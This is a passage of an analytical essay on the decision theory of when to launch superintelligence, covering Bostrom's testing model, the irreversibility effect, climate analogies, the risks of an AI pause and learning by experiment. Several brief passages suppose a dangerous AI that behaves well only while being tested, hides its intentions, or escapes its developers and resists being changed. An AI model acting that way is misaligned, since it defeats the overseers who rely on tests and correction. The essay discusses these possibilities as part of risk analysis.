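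Bostrom then compares this policy with the best fixed pause, in which the decision-maker starts with the same beliefs but runs no tests and launches on a preset date whatever the true risk.

### What one result does to the estimate

A simplified example, which leaves out safety progress, shows how the updating works. There are 700 systems, 100 at each level of risk. In the first test, 99 of the 100 safest systems pass, but only one of the 100 most dangerous does.

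| Risk | Systems at the start | Left after one pass | Left after two passes | Left after one fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 64 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** | **80%** |

Half of the systems pass the first test, so the estimates after a pass and after a fail must still average 50%. A pass followed by a fail returns the estimate to 50%, although very high and very low risks are now much less likely than middling ones.

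These tests are good at picking out terrible systems but poor at telling a fairly safe system from a moderately dangerous one. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. About six passes in a row would double the odds that a system is the safer of the two. In the first scenario, six tests would take well over a decade.

Safety progress makes passing a test less informative, because dangerous systems start to pass too. If the first test comes after every risk has fallen by a fifth, a pass leaves the average risk at 24%. If the test comes before that improvement, a pass leaves the average risk at 20%, and the improvement then lowers it to 16%. So there is some advantage in testing early, even if engineers are about to make the system safer.

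### What testing changes

The eight scenarios differ in how soon the system exists and how fast ordinary safety work proceeds before that date and during the later five-year phase. The table gives the average pause after the system exists and the average transition risk at launch, first for the best fixed pause and then for the policy that uses tests.

| System exists | Ordinary progress | Pause in years | Risk at launch | Gain in expected utility |
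|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 5% a year | 3.90 → 5.05 | 22.9% → 20.6% | 3.58% |
| now | 10% a year | 6.30 → 4.23 | 15.4% → 16.9% | 2.95% |
| in 5 years | 5% a year | 1.30 → 3.23 | 20.2% → 17.3% | 1.31% |
| in 5 years | 10% a year | 1.50 → 3.03 | 15.1% → 11.5% | 1.71% |
| in 10 years | 5% a year | 1.30 → 2.05 | 15.7% → 14.8% | 0.37% |
| in 10 years | 10% a year | 1.30 → 1.09 | 9.1% → 9.1% | 0.45% |
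| in 20 years | 5% a year | 1.30 → 0.93 | 9.4% → 9.6% | 0.28% |
| in 20 years | 10% a year | 0.30 → 0.25 | 4.2% → 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing lengthens the average pause in four scenarios and shortens it in the other four. It always raises expected utility, as free information should. (This gain is the value of information, not quasi-option value.)

The second scenario shows why testing can bring a launch forward. Without tests, the decision-maker has to treat every system as if its risk had started at 50%, and so waits 6.3 years. With tests, a system that started at 1% launches after 1.6 years on average. Waiting the other 4.7 years would have cut its risk only from about 0.5% to 0.3%, and about 11% of the people now alive would have died in that time. Even a system that started at 99% launches slightly before the fixed date, after 6.1 years on average, because safety progress then slows to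 2% a year, which is too little to justify the deaths during further waiting. The average risk at launch is higher with tests, but people gain more from the earlier launches than they lose from the extra risk.

In the first scenario, testing delays the dangerous systems more. A system that starts with a 99% risk is launched after 8.9 years on average instead of 3.9. But its risk has already fallen to 45% after 3.9 years, and five more years reduce it only to about 38%. The gains are small partly because a bad test result is of limited use when the best response is to wait for very slow progress. Bostrom attributes the small gains to several assumptions, including infrequent and insensitive tests, and adds that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on.

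Bostrom's published figures do not entirely match his description of the model. He says that the seven possible risks apply when the system first exists, but the calculated risks at launch match the published ones only if the seven risks apply at the start of each scenario, up to 20 years earlier. The choice of starting point does not affect the first two scenarios, where the system exists from the start.

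A second mismatch does affect them. According to the paper, the testing model keeps two earlier assumptions, that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to risk, but the fixed pauses match the formula above, which includes neither. For safety progress of 5% a year, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 22.8%, and the first scenario's fixed pause ends at 22.9%. With both assumptions, that pause should be 1.3 years, which is what Bostrom finds elsewhere for a system known to start at 50% risk. The directions of change are therefore more reliable than the exact dates.

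### Why the answer is a policy and not a date

In the first scenario, the same policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. The best fixed date, 3.9 years, is too late for the first system and too early for the second. Bostrom plots the launch times for all eight scenarios, and they fall on both sides of the fixed date, earlier when a system keeps passing its tests and later when it keeps failing them.

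A fixed launch date is a policy that ignores the test results, so the best policy can never do worse than the best date. Anyone who asks for a pause of exactly two years, or promises a launch in 2030, gives up whatever the tests could have added. The decision-maker can instead settle in advance how low the estimated risk must be at each stage to launch.

Developers can already use rules of this kind for ordinary failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who tests a system until new kinds of failure have become rare enough. A developer who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first good reading can be misled, because a lucky run will eventually turn up. Their method allows for this repeated checking when it calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next output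 will show a new kind of failure. For example, a developer who stops when the limit falls below 1% can be 95% confident that the chance is less than 1%.

Their rule also sets a condition on the evidence instead of a date, but the developer has to choose the 1%, whereas in Bostrom's model the acceptable risk is derived from what people would lose by waiting. A 1% limit would also be little comfort if a failure could kill everyone, since the system might produce millions of outputs a day.

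### When the assumptions fail

Bostrom assumes that test results are independent for a given level of risk. If a system's risk is 50%, its chance of passing the second test is 50% whether or not it passed the first. Real tests often share blind spots. In the extreme case, the second test always gives the same result as the first, and two passes leave the estimated risk at 20% instead of 12%. If there is an even chance that the second test merely repeats the first result, the estimate after two passes is about 16%.

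Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem for software such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent and calculate the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those doubts. They find that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the assumption makes little difference in some cases and has too large an effect to ignore in others.

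A decision-maker who overlooks the dependence between tests will launch too early after a run of passes and wait too long after a run of fails. One who allows for it will react less to each repeated result, so their launch times will move back towards the single fixed date. If a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well only while they lasted, even a long run of passes might not justify launching earlier.

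The second assumption is that the decision-maker knows how fast safety will improve. Gan points out that nobody has measured this. If progress in the first scenario is half as fast as planned, the average risk after 1.3 years, leaving test results aside, is 36% instead of 26%, and someone who trusts the schedule will launch a more dangerous system than they think.

As in Binder's model, slower progress can shorten the best wait. When ordinary progress drops from 10% to 5% a year in the first two scenarios, the best fixed pause shortens from 6.3 years to 3.9, and the accepted risk rises from 15.4% to 22.9%. If the rate of progress is uncertain, a failed test may mean either that the risk started high or that safety work is achieving little. Bostrom's model allows only the first explanation. If it allowed both, there would be more to learn from early tests, and they could be worth more than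 Bostrom calculates.

Bostrom also notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If they ignore every result, the policy reduces to the fixed pause and the gain disappears. If they act on passes but ignore fails, launches come earlier and are more dangerous. In the first scenario, a system that started at 99% and kept failing would then launch after 3.9 years, at a risk of 45%.

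If decision-makers respond to failed safety tests but ignore passed ones, launches come later, and more people die waiting for systems that were already safe enough. In the worst case, they keep choosing a short delay and never launch. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over the launch date. The people in charge might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they grew old, others with the same preference could have replaced them. The model also leaves out the ways a pause itself can go wrong, which Bostrom lists separately.

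## When better information later argues for less caution now

Henry's *irreversibility effect* is the claim that someone who expects better information before a later choice should keep more options open today. It always holds for a crossing, which is all or nothing. It can fail when people choose how far to go, or when what they do today changes the value of their later choices. In those cases, the prospect of better information can be a reason to take more risk now.

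Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give an exact statement. Let *x* be how far a decision-maker goes today, and let *x*₀ be the choice that leaves the most freedom later. Let *x*₊ be the best choice today if more informative evidence is on the way, and *x*₋ the best choice if the evidence will be less informative. The effect holds if

|*x*₊ − *x*₀| ≤ |*x*₋ − *x*₀|.

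If doing nothing keeps the most options open, *x*₀ is zero and the condition simplifies to *x*₊ ≤ *x*₋. In that case, expecting to learn more should never lead anyone to go further today.

Here, one source of evidence is "more informative" than another if everyone would do at least as well with the first, whatever they have to decide. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. For example, a test that can only show that a system is dangerous and a test that can only show that a system is safe are useful for different decisions, so neither is more informative than the other.

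### All or nothing

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves the effect for an irreversible yes-or-no act. Someone who has committed can't use later evidence, so its quality doesn't affect the value of committing now. Better evidence can only raise the value of waiting, so if waiting is right when the later evidence will be poor, it is still right when that evidence will be better.

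A better test can therefore change a decision to cross into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. In the crossing example, the decision changed to waiting when the test's reliability rose from 75% to 90%. The proof holds for any attitude to risk.

The prospect of better evidence never strengthens the case for making the transition on the first day. Better evidence can still make the transition happen sooner than it otherwise would, as more frequent warnings and Bostrom's tests sometimes did.

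### Harm that later knowledge can repair

Suppose a company can release a program to a share *x* of its customers but cannot take it back. The release earns 12*x*. The program has one of two equally likely faults, which will do damage worth 30*x*² next year unless the company applies the right repair. The company has time for only one repair.

If the company will learn nothing about the fault, it will guess right half the time, so the expected damage is 15*x*². It should then release the program to 40% of customers, which maximizes 12*x* − 15*x*². If a diagnosis next year will be right 80% of the time, the expected damage falls to 6*x*², and the company should release the program to everyone.

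Better information led the company to release the program to more customers, even though the release is irreversible and releasing nothing was the most cautious choice. The diagnosis saves 15*x*² − 6*x*² = 9*x*², so it is worth more when more customers have the program.

*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) generalizes this. Expecting later information is a reason to go further today if going further steadily raises the value of that information, and a reason to hold back if it steadily lowers it. A crossing is an extreme example of the second case, because the later information is useful only to someone who has waited.

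### Epstein's condition

Epstein's own condition looks at the effect of going slightly further. Suppose the decision-maker chooses *x* today, and news then leaves them with a probability *p* that one of two possible states of the world is the true one. They then make the best later choice *y* that *x* still allows. The value of being in that position is

*J*(*x*, *p*) = max over *y* of E[*U*(*x*, *y*)], using the probability *p*.

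Let *J*ₓ be the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, which is how much a little more of *x* today adds to the later value. Epstein's theorem says:

- if *J*ₓ is concave in *p*, then *x*₊ ≤ *x*₋
- if *J*ₓ is convex in *p*, then *x*₊ ≥ *x*₋

With more than two possible states, *p* is a list of probabilities. More informative evidence spreads later beliefs further apart without changing their average. This lowers the average of *J*ₓ if *J*ₓ is concave in *p*, which makes going further today look worse, and raises it if *J*ₓ is convex, which makes going further look better. If *J*ₓ is neither, some improvements in information favour going further and others favour holding back.

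In the software example, let *p* be the probability of the first fault. The company will repair whichever fault is likelier, so *J*ₓ is −60*x* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Its graph is a V, lowest at even odds and rising to zero when the company is certain which fault it is. This shape is convex, so better information favours a wider release.

In Epstein's example of highways and farms, by contrast, better information later argues for more caution now. A planner can pave farmland now or later but can never restore it. Paving an extra acre now does no harm if the planner later learns that more road is worthwhile, since they would have paved it then anyway. If they learn that farmland is worth more, they regret paving it. Better information spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart. Because regret cannot fall below zero, this raises average regret, so a planner who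 expects to learn more should pave less now. Better information does not change today's choice, however, if the planner would want more road after every possible report, or would wish they had kept more farmland after every one.

The effect can fail even in ordinary saving. Epstein considers someone who divides their wealth between three periods and will learn something about the return on savings before deciding how much to save the second time. Spending can't be undone, so saving keeps options open. But the information will also help them invest more wisely and so leave them better off later, which means they can afford to spend more now.

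The outcome depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if the coefficient is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the coefficient is 2. Epstein finds that expecting better information raises saving if the coefficient is below 1, lowers it if the coefficient is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

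### Warming

Some economists had cited Arrow, Fisher and Henry to argue that governments should cut emissions more today because they will know more about climate damage later. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot determine whether learning later justifies larger cuts now.

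A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people have emitted *x* = 5 units today. The next generation will gain 10*y* − *y*²/2 from its own emissions *y* and suffer damage of *θ*(*x* + *y*)²/2, where *θ* is the severity of warming. It cannot choose a negative *y*, because it cannot take gas out of the air. If it knows *θ* before choosing *y*, one more unit emitted today costs it:

| Severity *θ* | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
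|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later cost of one more unit today | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

Suppose *θ* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the next generation will know which value is correct, the average cost is 7. If it has to act on the average severity of 1, the cost is 7.5, so expecting to learn is a reason to emit more today. But if *θ* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average cost is 11.25 with learning and 10 without, so expecting to learn is a reason to emit less.

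Up to a severity of 2, the next generation responds to worse news by emitting less, which offsets part of the harm from today's emissions. Above 2, it has already stopped emitting and cannot cut further. Better information therefore favours restraint today only if the news might be so bad that later cuts could not make up for earlier emissions.

Ulph and Ulph derive a different sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In a working-paper version, they also add learning to an empirical model of warming and find that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions *less* today if they expect to learn more. This finding covers only the effect of learning, and large cuts could still be right for other reasons. Kolstad found another effect that favors smaller cuts today, because money spent on cutting emissions can be irreversible too. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty,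 learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that learning is no general argument for either higher or lower emissions today.

### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, work out when economics supports the *precautionary principle*. The Rio Declaration states this principle as the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. They interpret the principle to mean that a society that expects to learn more should take at least as much care today as one that does not.

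In their model, people consume amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂ of a good that may turn out to be toxic. A fraction *f* of the early consumption stays in the environment. In the second period, each unit that has accumulated does damage *θ*, and people receive news about *θ* before they choose *c*₂. They maximise

*u*(*c*₁) + E[max over *c*₂ of E[*v*(*c*₂ − *θ*(*f c*₁ + *c*₂)) | news]].

Here *u* and *v* are the utilities of early and later consumption. The answer depends on two features of *v*. *Absolute risk aversion* is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures dislike of risk. *Absolute prudence* is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly a riskier future makes someone save.

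Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reliably reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, *P* ≥ 2*A*. This condition is also sufficient if *θ* has only two possible values, if the risk is small, or if *v* belongs to a family that includes all the common utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. For any *v* outside that family, there are some risks and kinds of news for which better information increases early consumption.

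With constant relative risk aversion *γ*, the marginal utility of consuming *y* is *y* to the power −*γ*. Then *A* is *γ*/*y* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*y*, so *P* exceeds 2*A* exactly when *γ* is below 1.

People who consume more early can keep their total exposure unchanged only by consuming less in the second period. The theorem therefore depends on whether the prospect of news makes a unit of later consumption more or less valuable. People who know more will choose their later exposure better, so they will be better off on average and a lost unit will matter less to them. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad, which makes their later welfare more variable, and prudent people want more in reserve against that. The first effect grows with *A* and the second with *P*.

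Gollier and colleagues' numerical example has damage of either 0.8 or 1.15 per unit consumed, at even odds, and 90% of early consumption persists. Solving it for news that is right 70% of the time gives these levels of early consumption:

| *γ* | No news | News, and people can remove the stock | News, and they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

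In every row, early consumption is lower in the last column than in the one before it, so irreversibility favours caution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect. When *γ* is 2, though, this effect is smaller than the effect of being richer later, so people who expect news still consume more at first than people who expect none.

Nobody has settled how large *γ* is. Gollier and colleagues mention estimates from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 seems necessary to explain the historical returns on shares. They point out that many climate models use logarithmic utility, where *γ* is 1 and the two forces cancel. That assumption may be why learning hardly matters in those models.

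### How often the effect fails

Narain and colleagues think that Epstein's followers gave up on the irreversibility effect too easily. They object that Gollier and colleagues' condition is not necessary, because Epstein's theorem gives only a sufficient condition. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the condition is necessary for the effect to hold for *every* improvement in information, but a particular improvement may favour caution even when the condition fails. In the example with *γ* = 2 and no way to remove the stock, Gollier and colleagues find that slightly improving news that is right about 57% of the time lowers early consumption, while slightly improving news that is right about 67% of the time raises it.

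Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, later gave a necessary and sufficient condition and found that the answer is generally ambiguous outside a limited set of models.

Narain and colleagues' second objection is about what counts as flexible. In another of Epstein's models, a firm orders machinery before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can lead it to order more machinery or less, which Epstein took as a sign that the effect does not generally hold. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. A small plant gives the widest range if workers can easily replace machines, and a large plant does if they cannot. In both cases, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible plant.

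That correction is fair for the firm, but it makes the effect less useful as a guide to caution, because the flexible choice may be the larger commitment. An analyst also has to decide what counts as flexible before looking at the answer, or the effect will be true by definition.

Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in Epstein's savings problem. Standard utility functions use one number to represent both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. In simulations that separated the two, Narain and colleagues found that better information reduced saving only when people strongly preferred steady consumption, whether or not they disliked risk. They call this a special case because analysts usually add up an investment's benefits over time. It seems less special for decisions about a whole society's consumption, where a *γ* above 1 is well within the range of estimates.

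### Which steps are all or nothing

These conditions on prudence don't matter when deciding whether to make a transition that could kill everyone. After extinction, nobody is left to use what others would have learned, so Epstein's simple proof applies. In a transition made in many small steps, the same holds at the step after which nobody can stop it.

A decision falls outside this class if the decision-maker can still use later knowledge after going ahead. Suppose that in the crossing example, research during the next period will reveal whether safety is easy or hard, and will also provide a repair that raises the value of crossing in the hard case from 20 to 50. If the repair works only before launch, crossing now is worth 57.5 and waiting is worth 0.96 × (½ × 95 + ½ × 50) = 69.6, so the decision-maker should wait. If the research is equally good but the repair also works after launch,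 crossing now is worth 72.5, so they should cross.

A laboratory that expects to know next year how to fix its system's faults has a reason to release more today only if the fixes will still work after release. They may work on a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not on a system that has escaped its developers' control and can resist being changed.

Partial releases can involve both kinds of harm. Suppose each release in the software example also carries a small chance of an unrepairable catastrophe, with an expected cost of 6*x*. The company should then release to 20% of customers if it expects no diagnosis and to 50% if it expects one. Expecting the diagnosis therefore leads the company to accept 2.5 times the chance of catastrophe, even though the diagnosis does nothing about the catastrophe. If next year's evidence would instead show whether the catastrophe was a real possibility, it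 would be most useful to a company that had released little, so expecting it would be a reason to hold back.

Building up capability before a dangerous transition resembles emitting carbon. More powerful systems and more computing hardware today leave people closer to the transition later, when they may understand it better. If those people could respond to bad news by slowing down, their better knowledge would make today's build-up less dangerous and could justify a faster one. If they could no longer slow down, they would be like a generation that has already stopped emitting and cannot take carbon out of the air, and the prospect of better knowledge would be a reason to build more slowly now.

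## Losses from waiting that cannot be made good

In the climate examples, people who emit less today leave the next generation with more choices. But spending on emission cuts can be irreversible too. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between these two irreversibilities. While better evidence is still to come, the risk of permanent damage is a reason to emit less, and the risk of wasting money on equipment is a reason to delay buying it.

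Suppose a company can buy pollution filters for 50, and next year will show whether its pollution is harmful, with even odds. If it is, the company will need the filters anyway, and a year without them will have done permanent damage of 30. Waiting costs ½ × (50 + 30) = 40 on average, compared with 50 for buying now, so it is better to wait. If the permanent damage were 70, waiting would cost 60 on average and the company should buy now. If the company could sell unneeded filters for what it paid, buying now would cost 25 on average, and waiting would never be cheaper.

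Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that ordinary cost–benefit analysis ignores the sunk cost of acting, which makes early action look too good, and the permanence of the damage, which makes it look too bad. In Pindyck's simplest model, each extra tonne of pollution does the same damage however much is already there, and the sunk cost matters more. Action is justified only once the harm reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times the level that would justify it in ordinary analysis, the same multiple as for a factory.

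For greenhouse gases, economists have disagreed about which irreversibility has the stronger effect, the permanence of the gases or sunk investment in equipment. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, found a stronger effect from the permanence of the gases, contrary to earlier numerical work by Kolstad. They disagreed partly about definitions. Kolstad counted equipment as sunk if it wears out slowly. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, counted it as sunk only if it is hard to turn to other uses, which durable equipment may not be. On their definition, sunk equipment did not change how much a society should invest in the long run, while a pollutant that never decays raised that amount.

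That long-run result is not very surprising, because a society that has to keep replacing its filters never wants to get rid of them. The harder decision comes early, while evidence is still arriving. Fisher and Narain (2003) modelled that decision in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* and found that sunk equipment had the stronger effect after all. So even for the problem that economists have studied most, nobody can assume that the cautious-looking choice keeps more options open.

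### What a wait uses up

Delaying the crossing means that people die whom a successful crossing would have saved. A background catastrophe may also kill everyone during the wait, a risk already included in the hazard *h*. Finally, the option to cross may be lost because a temporary ban becomes permanent or a war leaves survivors who can no longer build the technology.

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people now alive. His model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, more than three times as high. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, and sets that chance to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Because most people die old, fewer would die during a short wait than the model implies.

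In the earlier case without discounting, the best launch date for people now alive was about 8 months away. At their actual death rate, which will rise only slowly over the next decade as they age, the acceptable risk drops from 19% to about 7%, and the best date is about ten years away. Some 600 million people would die in those ten years, but this loss justifies much less haste than the model implies.

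For people now alive, ordinary deaths are still the largest loss from waiting, at 0.75% a year compared with 0.1% for the background hazard in Binder's example. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live will rank the losses differently, because a year's delay hardly shortens a future that could last for many millions of years. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, recalls that Bostrom once considered this view and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years may be justified if it cuts existential risk by one percentage point. By that reckoning, a year's delay is as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. A background hazard of 0.1% a year is a million times worse, and so is a 0.1% chance each year that crossing becomes permanently impossible, if humanity could have no comparable future without it.

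Barnett doubts the argument, partly because it assumes that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be as valuable as one built soon. If human values are so fragile that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, a million years of cultural change might ruin it too.

The two views also differ on what counts as permanent. A ban that lasts a century is permanent for nearly everyone now alive, but for someone who counts all future lives, the main loss from a century's delay comes from the background hazard during that time.

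Views about whose lives count can also disagree about the value of the fallback, which is never crossing. With Bostrom's figures, never crossing means 40 more years of life and a safe crossing means 1,400, so never crossing is worth about 3 on the scale of the crossing example, instead of 40. Crossing is worth 20 even in the hard case, so bad news would not change the decision unless further work could make crossing safer, and waiting only for information would be a mistake. On the view that counts all future lives, never crossing could be almost worthless if a steady background hazard eventually ends everything. It could also be nearly as good as a safe crossing if people could remove that hazard without superintelligence.

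In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to leaving out future generations, since many people now alive care about them. Haggstrom also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. But that condition concerns who decides, and a majority might still choose to hurry.

### When the option can lapse

So far, anyone in the crossing example who waits and survives can still cross. Suppose instead that the wait carries a chance *z* that crossing becomes impossible for ever, with the fallback still available. Waiting is then worth

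0.96 × [(1 − *z*) × 67.5 + *z* × 40] = 64.8 − 26.4*z*.

Waiting is worth more than the 57.5 from crossing now as long as *z*, the chance that the option lapses at some point during the wait, is below about 28%. The 26.4 includes both the quasi-option value and the simple option value because a lapse destroys both. If the option had a 2% chance of lapsing each year, *z* would reach 28% after about 16 years.

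A lapse causes a loss only if safety is easy. If safety is hard, the decision-maker would have taken the fallback anyway, so losing the ability to cross makes no difference. The chance of a lapse *given that safety is easy* therefore has to stay below 28%. A ban that stays in force because tests keep finding danger is working as intended, and the loss arises only if the ban remains when crossing has become worthwhile.

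A lapse does more harm if the fallback involves crossing later. In the earlier variation, never crossing was worth 15, but more safety work raised the value of the fallback in the hard case to 45. Waiting is then worth 67.2 if the option survives and 14.4 if it lapses, so *z* has to stay below about 18%.

### How a pause could do lasting harm

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. People could repair some of these harms. Legislators can repeal clumsy rules that crowd out real safety work, and economies recover from recessions. If a pause comes too early and looks pointless, people will be less willing to pause again. They may change their minds once they see a real danger, though possibly too late.

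Other harms would be much harder to reverse. A pause that exempts national security could push AI work into secretive military projects and make a coup easier. An international ban could lead to conflict if governments accuse each other of cheating. Governments might also build a surveillance system to enforce a ban and keep it afterwards. Barnett compares this to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote.

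One reader of Bostrom's paper replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and so doesn't count against a pause that works. The failures still matter, because anyone who campaigns for a good pause may get a bad one. But the risks of a pause should be compared with the risks of not pausing, which also include an arms race, military secrecy and concentrated power. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much more likely a pause would make them.

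The same reader and Bostrom disagree about an *overhang*, the possibility that AI could advance explosively after a pause if hardware and algorithms kept improving during it. The reader answered that a real pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and that controlling large data centres is no harder than controlling nuclear material, which has not required global totalitarianism.

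A pause that covers only large data centres is fairly easy to enforce, but it leaves an overhang of better hardware and algorithms. Preventing the overhang would need far more intrusive enforcement. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, Barnett notes, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Algorithms improve through small experiments and published ideas, so stopping their progress would mean policing what researchers tell each other.

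An overhang is less dangerous if developers spend it on safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year. After a year's pause, it can carry out the development it had planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. It may be unwilling to use the rest that way if a rival is close behind.

### Would a ban be permanent?

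In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Such a ban could still end, so this range is not an estimate of *z*. If half of such bans never ended, *z* would be 5% to 25%. That is below the limit in the example, but 25% is close to it, and both the estimate and the example rest on guesses.

Some moratoria have ended, while others have led to lasting restrictions. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, soon ended, as did the 2014 moratorium on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty, and the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Many countries still ban human cloning. Barnett picked these cases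 as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a moratorium is to last.

Cloning may also be a poor guide, because a country gains little by allowing it. A country that broke a ban on advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Barnett therefore thinks a ban would probably need something like a global police state to last more than a few decades. If that is right, a permanent ban is less likely, but a failed ban could end in a transition that most people did not choose, at a risk they would not have accepted.

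Even the best-known supporters of a ban do not seem to want it to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom has said it is unlikely but possible that people will become too worried about AI ever to build it, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.

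A lasting agreement could also be a sensible response to bad news about safety. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence once existing systems make the danger clear. If they agreed because safety really was hard, they would lose little.

A ban that stays in place after good news is more worrying. Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. In the crossing example, there is a 5% risk of catastrophe even when safety is easy, so a regulator that insisted on proof would never allow the crossing, although it is worth 95 and the fallback is worth 40.

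The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who pauses. In Bostrom's comparison, a leading developer that pauses alone is the least likely to stop permanently, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a political movement against AI. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

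Legislators could lower *z* by making a ban expire unless they renew it. If they could not renew it, its end date, like a fixed launch date, would not depend on the evidence. They could instead specify in advance what evidence would end the ban. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory but that the criteria would be hard to specify precisely. This approach would also work only if the research still allowed under the ban could produce that evidence.

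## Evidence that comes with time and evidence that comes only from going closer

The crossing example assumes what Hanemann called independent learning, in which evidence arrives no matter what anyone does. With a dangerous technology, someone usually has to run an experiment to get evidence, and the experiment may itself be risky.

Evidence about a crossing can come from three sources. Some arrives with time, as when people who received a contaminated vaccine years ago either fall ill or stay well. Some comes from experiments that cannot cause the crossing, such as tests of a weaker system in a sealed laboratory. The rest comes only from moving closer to the point of no return. The owner of the lake, for example, learns more about its threshold only when the water reaches a new low. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes the same pattern for reserves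 with an unknown tipping point.

The value of waiting depends heavily on the source:

| How the decision-maker finds out whether safety is hard | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | 64.8 |
| An experiment that costs 5 reveals it | 59.8 |
| An experiment with a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe reveals it | 61.6 |
| Only crossing reveals it | 55.2 |

Crossing now is worth 57.5, so waiting is right unless only crossing reveals the answer. The experiment is worth running if it loses less than 7.3 in value, or if its own chance of causing catastrophe is below about 11%. That is a lot of risk to take for information, and it is acceptable here only because crossing without the experiment has a 42.5% chance of catastrophe and the experiment settles the question completely.

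### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI, which speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, at a rate of 5% a year in their numerical example. Each sector already using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to give it up. As in the warning model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. If that probability starts at 20%, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

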